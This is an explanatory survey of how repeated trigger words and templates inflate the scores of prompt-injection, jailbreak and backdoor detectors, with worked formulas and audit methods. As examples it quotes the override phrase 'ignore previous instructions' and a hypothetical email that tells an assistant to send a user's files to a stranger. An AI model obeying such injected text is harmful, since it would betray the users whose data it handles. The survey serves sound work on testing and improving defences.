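# Spurious word cues in adversarial benchmarks, and randomised triggers as a remedy

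## Detection benchmarks and the words that give the answer away

An adversarial detection benchmark is a set of labelled texts for testing whether a system can tell attacks, harmful requests or hidden misbehaviour from ordinary material. Attack examples are the texts the system should flag, and benign examples are the ones it should let through. A detector is anything that does the flagging, such as a keyword filter, a trained classifier, a guard model (a language model that screens another model's inputs or outputs), a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations), or a chat model that refuses.

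Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled a typical detection benchmark from 18 existing datasets. It holds about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious: requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), attempts to extract hidden system instructions, and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that puts an attacker's instructions into a model's input so that the model follows them instead of the application's own. The attacker may type it directly or plant it in an email or web page that the model will read. The benign texts include Enron office emails and everyday questions to chatbots.

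Other benchmarks deal with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when a particular string or condition appears in the input. The detector has to identify the compromised model, or the conversations in which the behaviour is active.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares seven prompt-injection detectors. They range from a list of hand-written keyword patterns, which flags a prompt on a single match, to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier built on a language model. Another detector counts single words and word pairs. It is easy to see why the keyword list flagged a prompt, but a language model often provides only a score.

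### What the scores measure

Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a detector scores four attack examples 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign examples 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four attacks, so its true-positive rate, the share of attack examples that it flags, is 75%. It also flags one of the five benign examples, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the fourth attack but raises the false-positive rate to 60%.

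AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attack example gets a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(attack score > benign score) + ½ P(attack score = benign score)

The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The attack has the higher score in 16 of them, the same score in one and the lower score in three, so the AUROC is 16.5/20, or 0.825. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

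Some papers instead report F1, which combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks. F1 depends heavily on the mix of the two classes. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) gives an example from a set of 731 recorded steps by AI agents, 525 of them unsafe. A rule that calls every step unsafe gets an F1 of 0.836 on this set, although it doesn't distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones. Its AUROC would be 0.5, since every safe step ties with every unsafe one.

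These figures depend only on how a detector ranks the examples. A detector that identifies what a text is meant to do therefore gets the same score as one that searches for a single word, if both rank the examples in the same order.

### Cues and triggers

A lexical cue is a word, phrase or string whose presence predicts the label. Many lexical cues are legitimate evidence. For example, a request that names a nerve agent is more often harmful than one that does not. A cue is spurious when it predicts the label in the benchmark but is not what the benchmark is meant to measure, and it may not predict the label elsewhere. If half the prompt injections in a test mention the same invented company and no benign text does, the company's name is a spurious cue. It raises the score of any detector that uses it, by an amount that depends on how often the name appears in each class.

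Counting how often a cue appears with each label is not enough to show whether it is spurious. AgentDojo is a test environment in which AI agents carry out tasks with tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. Its attack templates wrap the planted text in a pair of tags containing the word INFORMATION. Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, where a guard has to judge the agent's current action. The tags occur in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones, so a rule that flags every step with the tags in its history has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 37.0%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger still do not call the tags spurious. The tags mark text from an untrusted source, which a guard should take into account. Relying on the tags' exact spelling, however, would be spurious.

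Tool names in the same data are a clearer example. Memorising the usual label of each tool name gives an F1 of 0.901 when training and test steps come from the same task domains. The F1 falls to 0.495 when the test steps come from a domain left out of training, largely because only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another domain.

The word "trigger" has two meanings in this literature. A trigger word is a string that is common in attack data and makes a detector more likely to reject any text containing it, regardless of how the string is used. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this weakness in detectors "token trigger bias" in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. Their examples include "sudo" and "override", which a system administrator may type in routine work. A backdoor trigger is the part of an attack that switches on behaviour trained into a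 model, and it can be a string or a condition. If a benchmark uses the same backdoor trigger string in all its attack examples, a detector can learn that string as a trigger word and ignore the behaviour.

### Where the cues come from

Templates are the most obvious source of these word cues. A benchmark's builder writes one template and fills it in hundreds of times, so its wording appears in every attack example, as AgentDojo's tags do.

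Copying spreads phrases from one dataset to the next. According to Li and colleagues, explicit overrides, delimiter tricks and handcrafted variants of "ignore previous message" dominate the data on which developers train prompt-injection defences. They explain the danger with an inequality, in which training favours a surface feature when that feature shares far more information with the label than the text's intent does. Taken literally, the inequality cannot hold in a correctly labelled dataset, because intent determines the label there and no feature can be more informative. A weaker version of the argument still works, since training can favour a phrase that is nearly as informative as intent and much easier to learn.

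Text generated by a single model tends to repeat that model's patterns. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) used one open model to write 12,536 records of AI agents at work, some containing injected instructions, and checked them for such patterns. Of the 7,036 injected texts, 99.7% are unique, so a check for duplicates would find almost nothing. But 28.9% of the injected texts name an address at the same fictitious auditing domain, and a quarter contain the same four-word sequence. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trace the repetition to the single worked example in each set of generation instructions and to the model's tendency to reuse patterns it has seen.

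The benign examples in *AgentDrift* also contain cues. Some are hard negatives, written to include words typical of attacks. These work against a keyword list, since 97.3% of them contain at least one of 26 suspicious terms, compared with 71.0% of the successful attacks. However, 75.3% of the hard negatives also mention the sum of $5,000, which a detector could learn as a sign of innocence. The names of the invented users and companies are an even stronger cue. A lookup that finds the same set of names in the training data and guesses the category that usually goes with it correctly classifies 86.1% of the test records, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common class.

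The two classes may also have different authors. LinuxArena tests monitors for agents that work on live software systems, and in part of its public sample, people wrote the attacks while a Claude model produced the honest records. Demirkiran and Ernstberger separated 176 attack records from 400 honest ones with an AUROC of 0.910 using only the average length of the shell commands, which were shorter in the attacks. Authorship may not be the whole explanation, since length alone still gave 0.943 when they used only records from a single model. They claim only that the two collections are easy to separate, not that any monitor relies on length.

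The most common problem is probably benign text from an unrelated source, because it is convenient to use ready-made emails or chatbot questions as the benign half of a test. Six of the datasets in Fomin's collection are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of those datasets also gives the label. A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin's probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where the test texts are new but come from familiar datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Some of that fall must be due to unfamiliar kinds of attack rather than to the loss of cues. Single-class datasets are also not the only cause, since Fomin found a gap of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both classes.

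### Two precedents from language understanding

Researchers studying language understanding encountered the same problem years earlier. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which models did well on reading and reasoning tests even after researchers had removed the part of the input needed to answer the question. The paper attributes much of this success to the design of the tasks and to vague instructions given to the people who wrote the data.

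Natural language inference was one of the first cases. In this task, a system must classify a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. For the two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone. It treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Without the premise the question has no answer, so accuracy should have been close to that of always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it was 67.0%, against a baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it was 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% for new ones, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

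Gururangan and colleagues looked for the words responsible by computing the pointwise mutual information of each word with each label, log[p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))], which is high when the two occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. "Nobody", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, because the quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it. "Animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, evidently because the workers followed an example in the annotation guidelines, which illustrated entailment with two dogs in a field and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors".

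Full inference models also benefited from these cues. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, but 72.7% on the items that fastText had got wrong. Those items may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the cues helped. Deleting the easy items would not have solved the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in the other two classes, where it becomes a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues recommended balancing the cues across the labels.

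Rewording a dataset after it has been collected does little to remove these cues. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (Nguyen, 2023), a small pretrained model reached 69.37% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. The most effective of five automatic schemes for rewording the training data lowered this by only 1.14 points.

The clearest test of balancing used a benchmark for argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, and the system must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, scored 77%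 in its best run, compared with an average of about 80% for untrained people.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) measures how well single words predict which of an item's two warrants is correct. A cue's coverage is the share of items in which it occurs in only one warrant, and its productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is the correct one. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. Choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing at random on the other items, would therefore be right about 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). On the test set alone, the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so much of the accuracy available from cues there must come from other words, such as "is", "do" and "are", which Niven and Kao also found to be cues.

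They then trained BERT on incomplete items, and afterwards repeated the tests on a balanced version of the data. They balanced it by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Every warrant is therefore right once and wrong once, so no word in a warrant can favour either answer.

| What BERT received | Best accuracy, original test | Best accuracy, balanced test |
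|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 51.8% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 50.2% |

Niven and Kao add the four points gained from the reason to the two gained from the claim, and conclude that cues explain the entire 77%. Adding differences between best runs is imprecise. The balanced test is much better evidence, because mean and median accuracy on complete items were both about 50%. According to the text, BERT was trained on the original data, but the caption to the balanced results also mentions balanced training data. The discrepancy matters because a footnote reports that training on the negated items does raise accuracy above chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to other word patterns that link claims with warrants. If the text is right, the experiment shows that what BERT had learnt from the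 original data was useless without the cues, but it doesn't rule out that BERT could have learnt something better from different data.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reports that models trained on mirrored items as well as the originals did no better than guessing, and takes this as a sign that words and phrases alone cannot solve the task. Given the result above, a likelier explanation is that the models had relied on words and phrases all along, and that mirroring had made those cues useless.

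Niven and Kao could balance their data easily because the wrong warrant in each item was written to support the opposite claim, so negating the claim produced a valid new item. This method doesn't carry over to detection benchmarks, because negating a sentence in a prompt injection does not reliably make the injection benign. The builder of a detection benchmark therefore has to balance the cues while writing the examples.

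## How a fixed trigger inflates a detection score

If one phrase appears in most of a benchmark's attack examples, a detector can score well by looking for that phrase alone. Its score depends on c, the share of attack examples that contain the phrase, and b, the share of benign examples that contain it. The simplest such detector flags every text that contains the phrase and no others, so its true-positive rate is c and its false-positive rate is b.

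To find its AUROC, give each text a score of 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 if it does not, and compare a random attack with a random benign text. The attack scores higher when it contains the phrase and the benign text does not, which has probability c(1 − b). The two tie when both contain the phrase or neither does, which has probability cb + (1 − c)(1 − b). Counting ties as half gives

AUROC = c(1 − b) + ½[cb + (1 − c)(1 − b)] = (1 + c − b)/2

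If 80% of the attacks and 2% of the benign texts contain the phrase, a detector that checks only for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.89. Its AUROC depends only on the difference between these two rates, so a cue can help a lot even when it is common in benign text. AgentDojo's INFORMATION tags are in the history of every unsafe step and 37.0% of the safe ones, so checking for the tags alone would give an AUROC of 0.815.

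Most detectors have other evidence as well. Suppose a detector puts every text with the phrase at the top of its ranking, in random order, and ranks the remaining texts by their content. Let A be its AUROC on the texts without the phrase. Its overall AUROC is then

AUROC = c(1 − b) + ½cb + (1 − c)(1 − b)A

With the same values of c and b, this comes to 0.792 + 0.196A. A detector with an A of 0.6, not much better than chance, gets 0.91 overall. A much better one, with an A of 0.9, gets 0.97. The phrase raises both scores and shrinks the 30-point difference between the detectors to about six points.

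### Attacks with and without the phrase

The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is an average over two groups of attacks. If R1 is the recall on attacks that contain the phrase and R0 the recall on those that do not, the reported figure is

R = c·R1 + (1 − c)·R0

If 90% of the attacks in a benchmark contain the phrase, and a detector finds 98% of those but only 40% of the others, its reported recall is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.92. The detector misses 60% of the attacks that lack the phrase, though someone reading the reported figure would expect it to miss only about 8%. Doubling recall on the attacks without the phrase to 80% would raise the reported recall only to 0.96, so a developer has little incentive to improve it.

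Suppose a fraction c of the attacks in a benchmark contain the trigger phrase, and a detector's recall is R1 on those attacks, R0 on the rest and R overall. The inflation, R − R0, equals c(R1 − R0), so it is large only if the phrase is common and the detector does much better when the phrase is present. An evaluator can estimate both factors by reporting recall separately for attacks with and without the phrase, but the estimate of R0 is imprecise if few attacks lack it. If only 100 of 1,000 attacks lack the phrase and R0 is measured at 40%, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. If every attack contains the phrase, c is 1, the reported recall is R1, and the benchmark provides no information about R0.

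A gap between R1 and R0 does not prove that the detector relies on the phrase, because attacks without the phrase may be subtler in other ways, just as the inference items that fastText got wrong may have been harder in general. A better comparison runs the detector on the same attacks twice, once as written and once with the phrase deleted, provided that they are still attacks without it.

The false-positive rate also depends on how many texts contain the phrase. Suppose the detector flags 95% of the benign texts that contain it and 1% of the others. If only 2% of the benign texts in the benchmark contain the phrase, the reported false-positive rate is 2.9%. At an organisation where 20% of harmless messages contain it, the rate would be 19.8%. Researchers have measured false alarms of this kind in prompt-injection detectors. A benchmark whose benign texts come from general office email would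 do little to reveal them.

### Where the detector met the phrase

These formulas take the detector's response to the phrase as given. Whether it responds at all depends on its training data.

The phrase is usually in both the training and the test data because a researcher has split one collection at random, so the detector is tested on a phrase it has already learned. An official test split does not prevent this if it comes from the same source as the training data. Fomin measured an AUROC of 0.997 on official test splits, about the same as in cross-validation. Across the six datasets with official splits, the loss of accuracy when a dataset was left out ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, so an average correction would be of little use to someone working with a single dataset.

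Fomin also looked for such cues inside the classifiers using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features, ideally one concept each. He trained a classifier on these features and checked how much of each feature's weight remained when he left out one dataset at a time. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the top features lost their weight or changed sign, and he counts these as shortcuts. This is probably an overcount, because the measure uses each feature's worst result across the datasets. A feature that correctly identifies a kind of attack found in only one dataset would also lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

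If a phrase occurs only in the test data, a detector trained elsewhere cannot have learned it, so R1 and R0 should be similar and the score is probably not inflated. The phrase can still help the detector if its developer uses the test to set the threshold or to choose between versions. It is more likely to mislead an audit. Auditors often fit a simple word-counting classifier to part of a benchmark and test it on the rest, to find the score that vocabulary alone can achieve, known as the lexical floor. This classifier can learn the phrase. With c at 0.8 and b at 0.02, it will reach an AUROC of about 0.89 even if it learns nothing else. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 then looks worse than a word counter, although only the word counter was trained on examples from the benchmark.

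A third possibility is that the developer trained the detector on the benchmark's phrase without ever seeing the benchmark, because variants of "ignore previous message" recur throughout public attack data, as Li and colleagues found. A new benchmark with the same wording will then inflate the score as much as a random split does, even though the training and test data look separate. A search for duplicate texts would miss the problem, and so would leaving out one dataset at a time if the phrase also occurs in the others. Wording common to many datasets may therefore have raised even the AUROC of 0.912 that Fomin obtained with that method. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial detector's training data, but they can delete the phrase from the attack examples and see whether the score falls.

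### Why training favours the phrase

A simple classifier shows why a detector learns such a phrase rather than better evidence. The classifier gives each word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights for a text and turns the sum into a probability of attack. All the weights start at zero, so every text starts at 50%. Training then raises a word's weight for each attack that contains it and lowers the weight for each benign text that contains it. If the two classes are the same size, the average first change in a weight is proportional to c − b, which also determines the AUROC of the one-phrase rule.

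The first increase in weight for a phrase found in 80% of attacks and 2% of benign texts is 13 times as large as for a word found in 10% of attacks and 4% of benign texts. Once the phrase has a large weight, the classifier gives most attacks a high probability of being attacks. Errors drive the weight changes in training, and few errors are left on those attacks, so the weights of other words grow slowly.

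Experiments with deliberately planted cues give a similar picture for language models, though these are far more complicated. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a date, a country name or an HTML tag into the training texts of one class, then fine-tuned language models to classify the texts. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training only some small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions of change training can use. Mateos Salles's thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (2026), extends this work.

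The main experiments cover six models from Snowflake, Apple and Meta, with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and four datasets:

- IMDB, film reviews that are positive or negative;
- Financial Classification, financial texts in three classes;
- CommonSenseQA, questions with five possible answers;
- Bias in Bios, biographies in 28 classes.

The insertion went into 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the texts in the chosen class. Each affected text received either one "token" or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of its length. A token here means a whole inserted item, such as the date 2078-07-19, which a language model would normally split into several pieces.

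The researchers put a date into every training text of one class and then tested the model on 25,000 texts that all contained a date. When the date had marked class 0 in training, the model assigned 24,686 of the test texts to class 0. When it had marked class 1, the model assigned 24,488 to class 1. A model fine-tuned without insertions split the same number of texts 14,003 to 10,997. The date perfectly predicted the class in the training data (c = 1 and b = 0), so the model could be expected to learn it. More importantly, the date overrode almost everything else in the text. In a detection benchmark where only the attacks contain the trigger, the same behaviour would look like nearly perfect accuracy.

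The other experiments compare accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on a copy that contains the insertions. The inflation is accuracy on the copy minus accuracy on the clean set, which Mateos Salles and colleagues call "accuracy degradation". The LoRA columns below show the inflation, in percentage points, for IMDB when half the texts of the chosen class contain insertions equal to 10% of their length. The last column shows it for full fine-tuning, in which training changes all the weights. That column is only a rough comparison because Mateos Salles and colleagues do not state the strength of the insertions there.

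| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs (22 million) | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| Arctic-embed-l (335 million) | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
| OpenELM-270M | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| OpenELM-3B | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.85 | not tested |

These numbers understate the effect on the affected texts because they are averages that include many texts with no insertion. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. If the test copies follow the training set-up, as the description implies, half the texts in one of the two classes contain the insertions, so the largest possible gap on IMDB is 25 points. The 20.14-point gap for the smallest model then means that the insertions raised its accuracy on the affected reviews by about 81 points. For Llama-3-8B the increase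 was only about 4 points, probably because it could already classify most of the reviews correctly.

On CommonSenseQA, which has five classes, the largest possible gap is about 10 points, and the smallest model reached a gap of 10.04 points at ranks 16 and 32. So it must have answered nearly every affected question correctly with the insertions and incorrectly without them. An evaluator who saw only a 10-point difference in overall accuracy could easily miss this.

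Mateos Salles and colleagues blame LoRA in particular, but their evidence is weaker here. Full fine-tuning also produced a gap in all five models tested, and for OpenELM-3B the gap was larger than at any LoRA rank. They also report that a higher rank widens the gap when each text contains a single insertion and narrows it when each contains many. This holds for several combinations of model and dataset, but both patterns have exceptions. For example, when a single date was inserted into IMDB texts, the gap for Arctic-embed-l fell slightly as the rank rose, from 4.21 points to 3.62.

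Longer training helped more than the paper's summary suggests. The smallest model's gap at rank 1 fell from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 5.27 after 30,000, but it did not disappear. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model still had a gap of 12.3 points after 7,500 steps. Placing the insertions at the beginning, at the end or at random made almost no difference.

In many runs, different texts contained different dates, and the models still learned the cue, evidently by treating any date as a marker of the class. Randomising the trigger across examples is therefore not enough if all the strings are of a kind that is easy to recognise and rare in the other class.

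The thesis explains these results in terms of directions in the model's internal representation of a text. An insertion shifts every affected text in roughly the same direction, so the corrections that training makes for these texts point the same way and add up. Corrections based on meaning point in many different directions, because each text says something different. One added dimension can capture the cue, while capturing meaning takes several. Mateos Salles presents this as a set of plausible assumptions that fit the results, not as a proof.

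Much weaker cues also influence trained models. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) gave language models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it in the training data with the 50 least associated. In a model trained on SNLI, the associated words, which included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", raised the probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 points on average. For RTE, a much smaller dataset, the only reported figure was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect may differ in complete sentences.

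### When is a predictive word spurious?

Researchers agree that a detector shouldn't rely on a phrase that a benchmark's builder inserted, but they disagree about words that occur naturally and do predict the label. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label, because a word's meaning always depends on context. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not". In a balanced test with two classes, their criterion requires that exactly half the texts containing any given word belong to each class.

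Gardner and colleagues also show why real datasets fail to stay balanced. Suppose a phrase initially appears in as many attacks as benign texts, but the benchmark's creator discards a share r of the benign texts containing it because they look suspicious. For every attack with the phrase, 1 − r benign texts with it remain, so the probability that a text with the phrase is an attack rises from one half to 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.9, the probability is 0.91. This probability does not depend on the number of texts, so collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias, but makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use this model to derive a significance test for individual words.

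Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this criterion treats different kinds of words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. The correlation for "pizza" could easily reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza, but the one for "amazing" would change only if the word came to mean something else. Eisenstein therefore asks whether the correct label would stay the same if only the word changed, a property known as counterfactual invariance.

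He uses a small artificial grammar to show that the two tests can disagree. A positive statement takes the form "is great" or "isn't disappointing", and a negative one "is disappointing" or "isn't great". "Isn't" doesn't predict the label only if it is equally common in positive and negative statements. For "great" not to predict it either, the two forms within each class must be equally likely. Any other mixture makes at least one of the words predictive, even if the writers are unbiased. In the balanced case, changing either word still reverses the meaning of the statement, so a word can determine the label without predicting it. Other words, such as "pizza", can predict the label without affecting it.

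Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify a spurious cue, and that someone who knows the task has to judge what the label should depend on. He recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the label. This standard is more practical for detection benchmarks, since nearly every word in a real collection of attacks would fail the stricter one.

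The two positions are closer than they seem, because Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately. They object to counting it as evidence that a machine understands language. The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark is for. Detection benchmarks have to serve both buyers, who want to know how many attacks a detector will catch in real traffic, and researchers, who may want to know whether it recognises an attack in unfamiliar words.

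Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish a word's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text of another class would give that text the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, while "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. They call both kinds of word spurious because neither is sufficient, but a model should ignore the director's name, whereas it has to use "not" together with the words around it.

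### The case of "ignore previous instructions"

The phrase "ignore previous instructions" is harder to judge as a spurious cue than an invented company name or a planted date, because people who attack language models do write it. By the criterion of Gardner and colleagues, it is spurious in any balanced benchmark unless half the texts that contain it are benign. A builder could reach that proportion by adding security articles and bug reports that quote the phrase. The benchmark would then test whether a detector can distinguish attacks from harmless uses of the phrase, but it would no longer indicate how the detector performs on ordinary traffic, where harmless uses may be very rare.

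Eisenstein's question has no single answer here. Suppose an email tells an AI assistant to ignore its previous instructions and send the user's files to a stranger. It would still be a prompt injection without the phrase about ignoring instructions, so the phrase is not necessary. But if someone added the phrase to a harmless email as a command to the assistant, most people would call the result an attempted injection, even though it has no further aim. A security newsletter that quotes the phrase is still harmless. The label depends on who is instructing whom, and the phrase is evidence about that.

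Relying on a trigger phrase as one piece of evidence of an attack is sound where harmless messages rarely contain it. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attack, and that the phrase is in 20% of attacks and in one harmless message in 10,000. A million messages would then include about 200 attacks and 100 harmless messages with the phrase. Two-thirds of the messages containing it would be attacks, which is a good reason to look at them more closely. At a security company where 1% of harmless messages quote the phrase, about 10,000 harmless messages would contain it, along with the same 200 attacks, so only 2% of the messages with the phrase would be attacks. A detector that flags the phrase automatically would be useful in the first case but a nuisance at the security company.

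It is never sound to treat the absence of the phrase as a sign of safety, because even in the favourable example 80% of the attacks don't contain it. Attackers can also stop using the phrase once they learn that detectors look for it, whereas film reviewers have no such reason to stop writing "amazing". A correlation that would be reliable enough in sentiment analysis may therefore not last in attack detection, even if it is accurate when the benchmark appears.

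Testing whether a detector relies too heavily on the phrase requires invariance tests and sensitivity tests, both described in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, such as the wording of an injected command, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, such as turning the command into a quotation, and checks that the prediction changes.

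Results from the second kind are harder to interpret, because changing the context also introduces other unfamiliar features. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with inference models that tend to assume entailment when two sentences share most of their words. On pairs that share most of their words but lack entailment, RoBERTa-large was correct 93.6% of the time in ordinary MultiNLI data and 56.2% of the time in HANS, a test set built to expose this habit. But the HANS pairs also contain constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as sentences with "probably", so word overlap can't be the only cause of the lower score. Similarly, a detector that flags a quoted command may be relying on the phrase, or its training data may have included too few security newsletters.

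Backdoor triggers do not fit neatly into either definition. If a model misbehaves only when a certain string is present, removing the string stops the misbehaviour, so by Eisenstein's test the string is a cause and not a spurious cue. A detector that searches for the string would be correct for that model but useless for a model with a different trigger. If the benchmark claims to measure backdoor detection in general, that claim makes the string spurious, even though the string causes the misbehaviour in that model.

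## How to check a benchmark for word cues

Benchmark builders can look for word cues in several ways, and the quickest take only minutes. Counting words, training a word-counting classifier, leaving out part of the input and looking up repeated material need only the texts and their labels. Masking or swapping a suspected cue takes more work, because it also requires a detector to test and often newly written texts.

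### Counting words by label

The simplest check goes through the vocabulary one word at a time. It compares the share of attacks among the texts that contain the word with the share of attacks in the whole benchmark. The significance test of Gardner and colleagues uses the statistic

z = (p̂(y|x) − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word x, p̂(y|x) is the share of those texts with the label y, and p0 is the share expected if the word carries no information about the label. The denominator is the standard error of the share, so z is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares.

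Suppose half the texts in a benchmark are attacks, and a word appears in 100 texts, 90 of them attacks. The numerator is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the denominator is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so z is 8. For a single word, a value that large would almost never occur by chance.

But when thousands of words are tested, some will look unusual by chance. At the usual 5% level, where z must be above 1.96 or below −1.96, a list of 10,000 uninformative words would produce about 500 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction reduces this number by dividing the significance level by the number of words tested. For 10,000 words, the level becomes 0.000005 and the threshold for z rises to about 4.6. The word in the example still passes this threshold easily.

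p0 should equal the share of texts in the benchmark that are attacks. If that share is 7%, a word that appears in 100 texts, 30 of them attacks, has a z of about 9, even though most of the texts containing it are benign.

A large z means that the association is probably real, but the word may still be of little use to a detector. If the first example came from a benchmark of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign texts, the word would appear in 9% of the attacks and 1% of the benign texts. A detector that checked only for this word would have an AUROC of 0.54. In a much larger collection, a word that appears in 100,000 texts, 51% of them attacks, has a z of 6.3 but is almost useless to a detector. An audit should therefore list the word's frequency in each class next to its z.

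The test also misses rare cues. In a balanced benchmark, a word that appears only in attacks has z = √n, so it must appear in at least 21 texts to pass the corrected threshold. If a builder used 500 invented company names, each in ten attacks, the test would flag none of them, although together they would identify 5,000 attacks.

Someone still has to read the resulting list to separate reasonable evidence from spurious cues. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote their training set of about 8,000 texts, and a classifier based on word counts labelled 88.9% of them correctly. Its strongest cues for high stakes included "safety", "crisis" and "emergency", which are reasonable evidence. Those for low stakes included "minor", "simple"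 and "whiskers", the last presumably from stories about pets. McKenzie and colleagues removed the examples with the most confounding words, but they report that phrases such as "minor wound" still sometimes misled the finished probe.

### Training a word counter

A TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) classifier combines all these words into one score. In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by log(N/df), where N is the number of texts and df is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 texts, each occurrence of a word counts as 4.6 if ten texts contain it and 0.7 if 500 do. A standard method such as logistic regression then learns one weight per word.

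To measure the lexical floor, an auditor divides the benchmark into, say, five parts, trains the classifier on four and uses it to score the fifth. The auditor repeats this until every text has a score. The floor is the AUROC of those scores. Texts made from the same template or document should stay in the same part, because otherwise the classifier can recognise near-copies of its training texts and the floor will be too high.

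Unlike the word-by-word test, the classifier can add up many cues that are too weak or too rare to stand out individually. But it ignores word order and can't learn from a string that occurs only once. If every attack contained a different date, a simple TF-IDF classifier would treat each date as a new word and might find nothing, whereas the language models that Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned learned to respond to dates in general.

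### Leaving out part of the input

The hypothesis-only test for language inference can be adapted to any detection benchmark whose items have several parts. In a compliance benchmark, for example, each item contains a written rule and a case, such as a company's handling of customer data, and the detector must decide whether the case breaks the rule. Keeping the data for 400 days violates a rule that requires deletion within 90 days, but it might not violate a different rule. Neither the rule nor the case alone should therefore be enough to predict the label.

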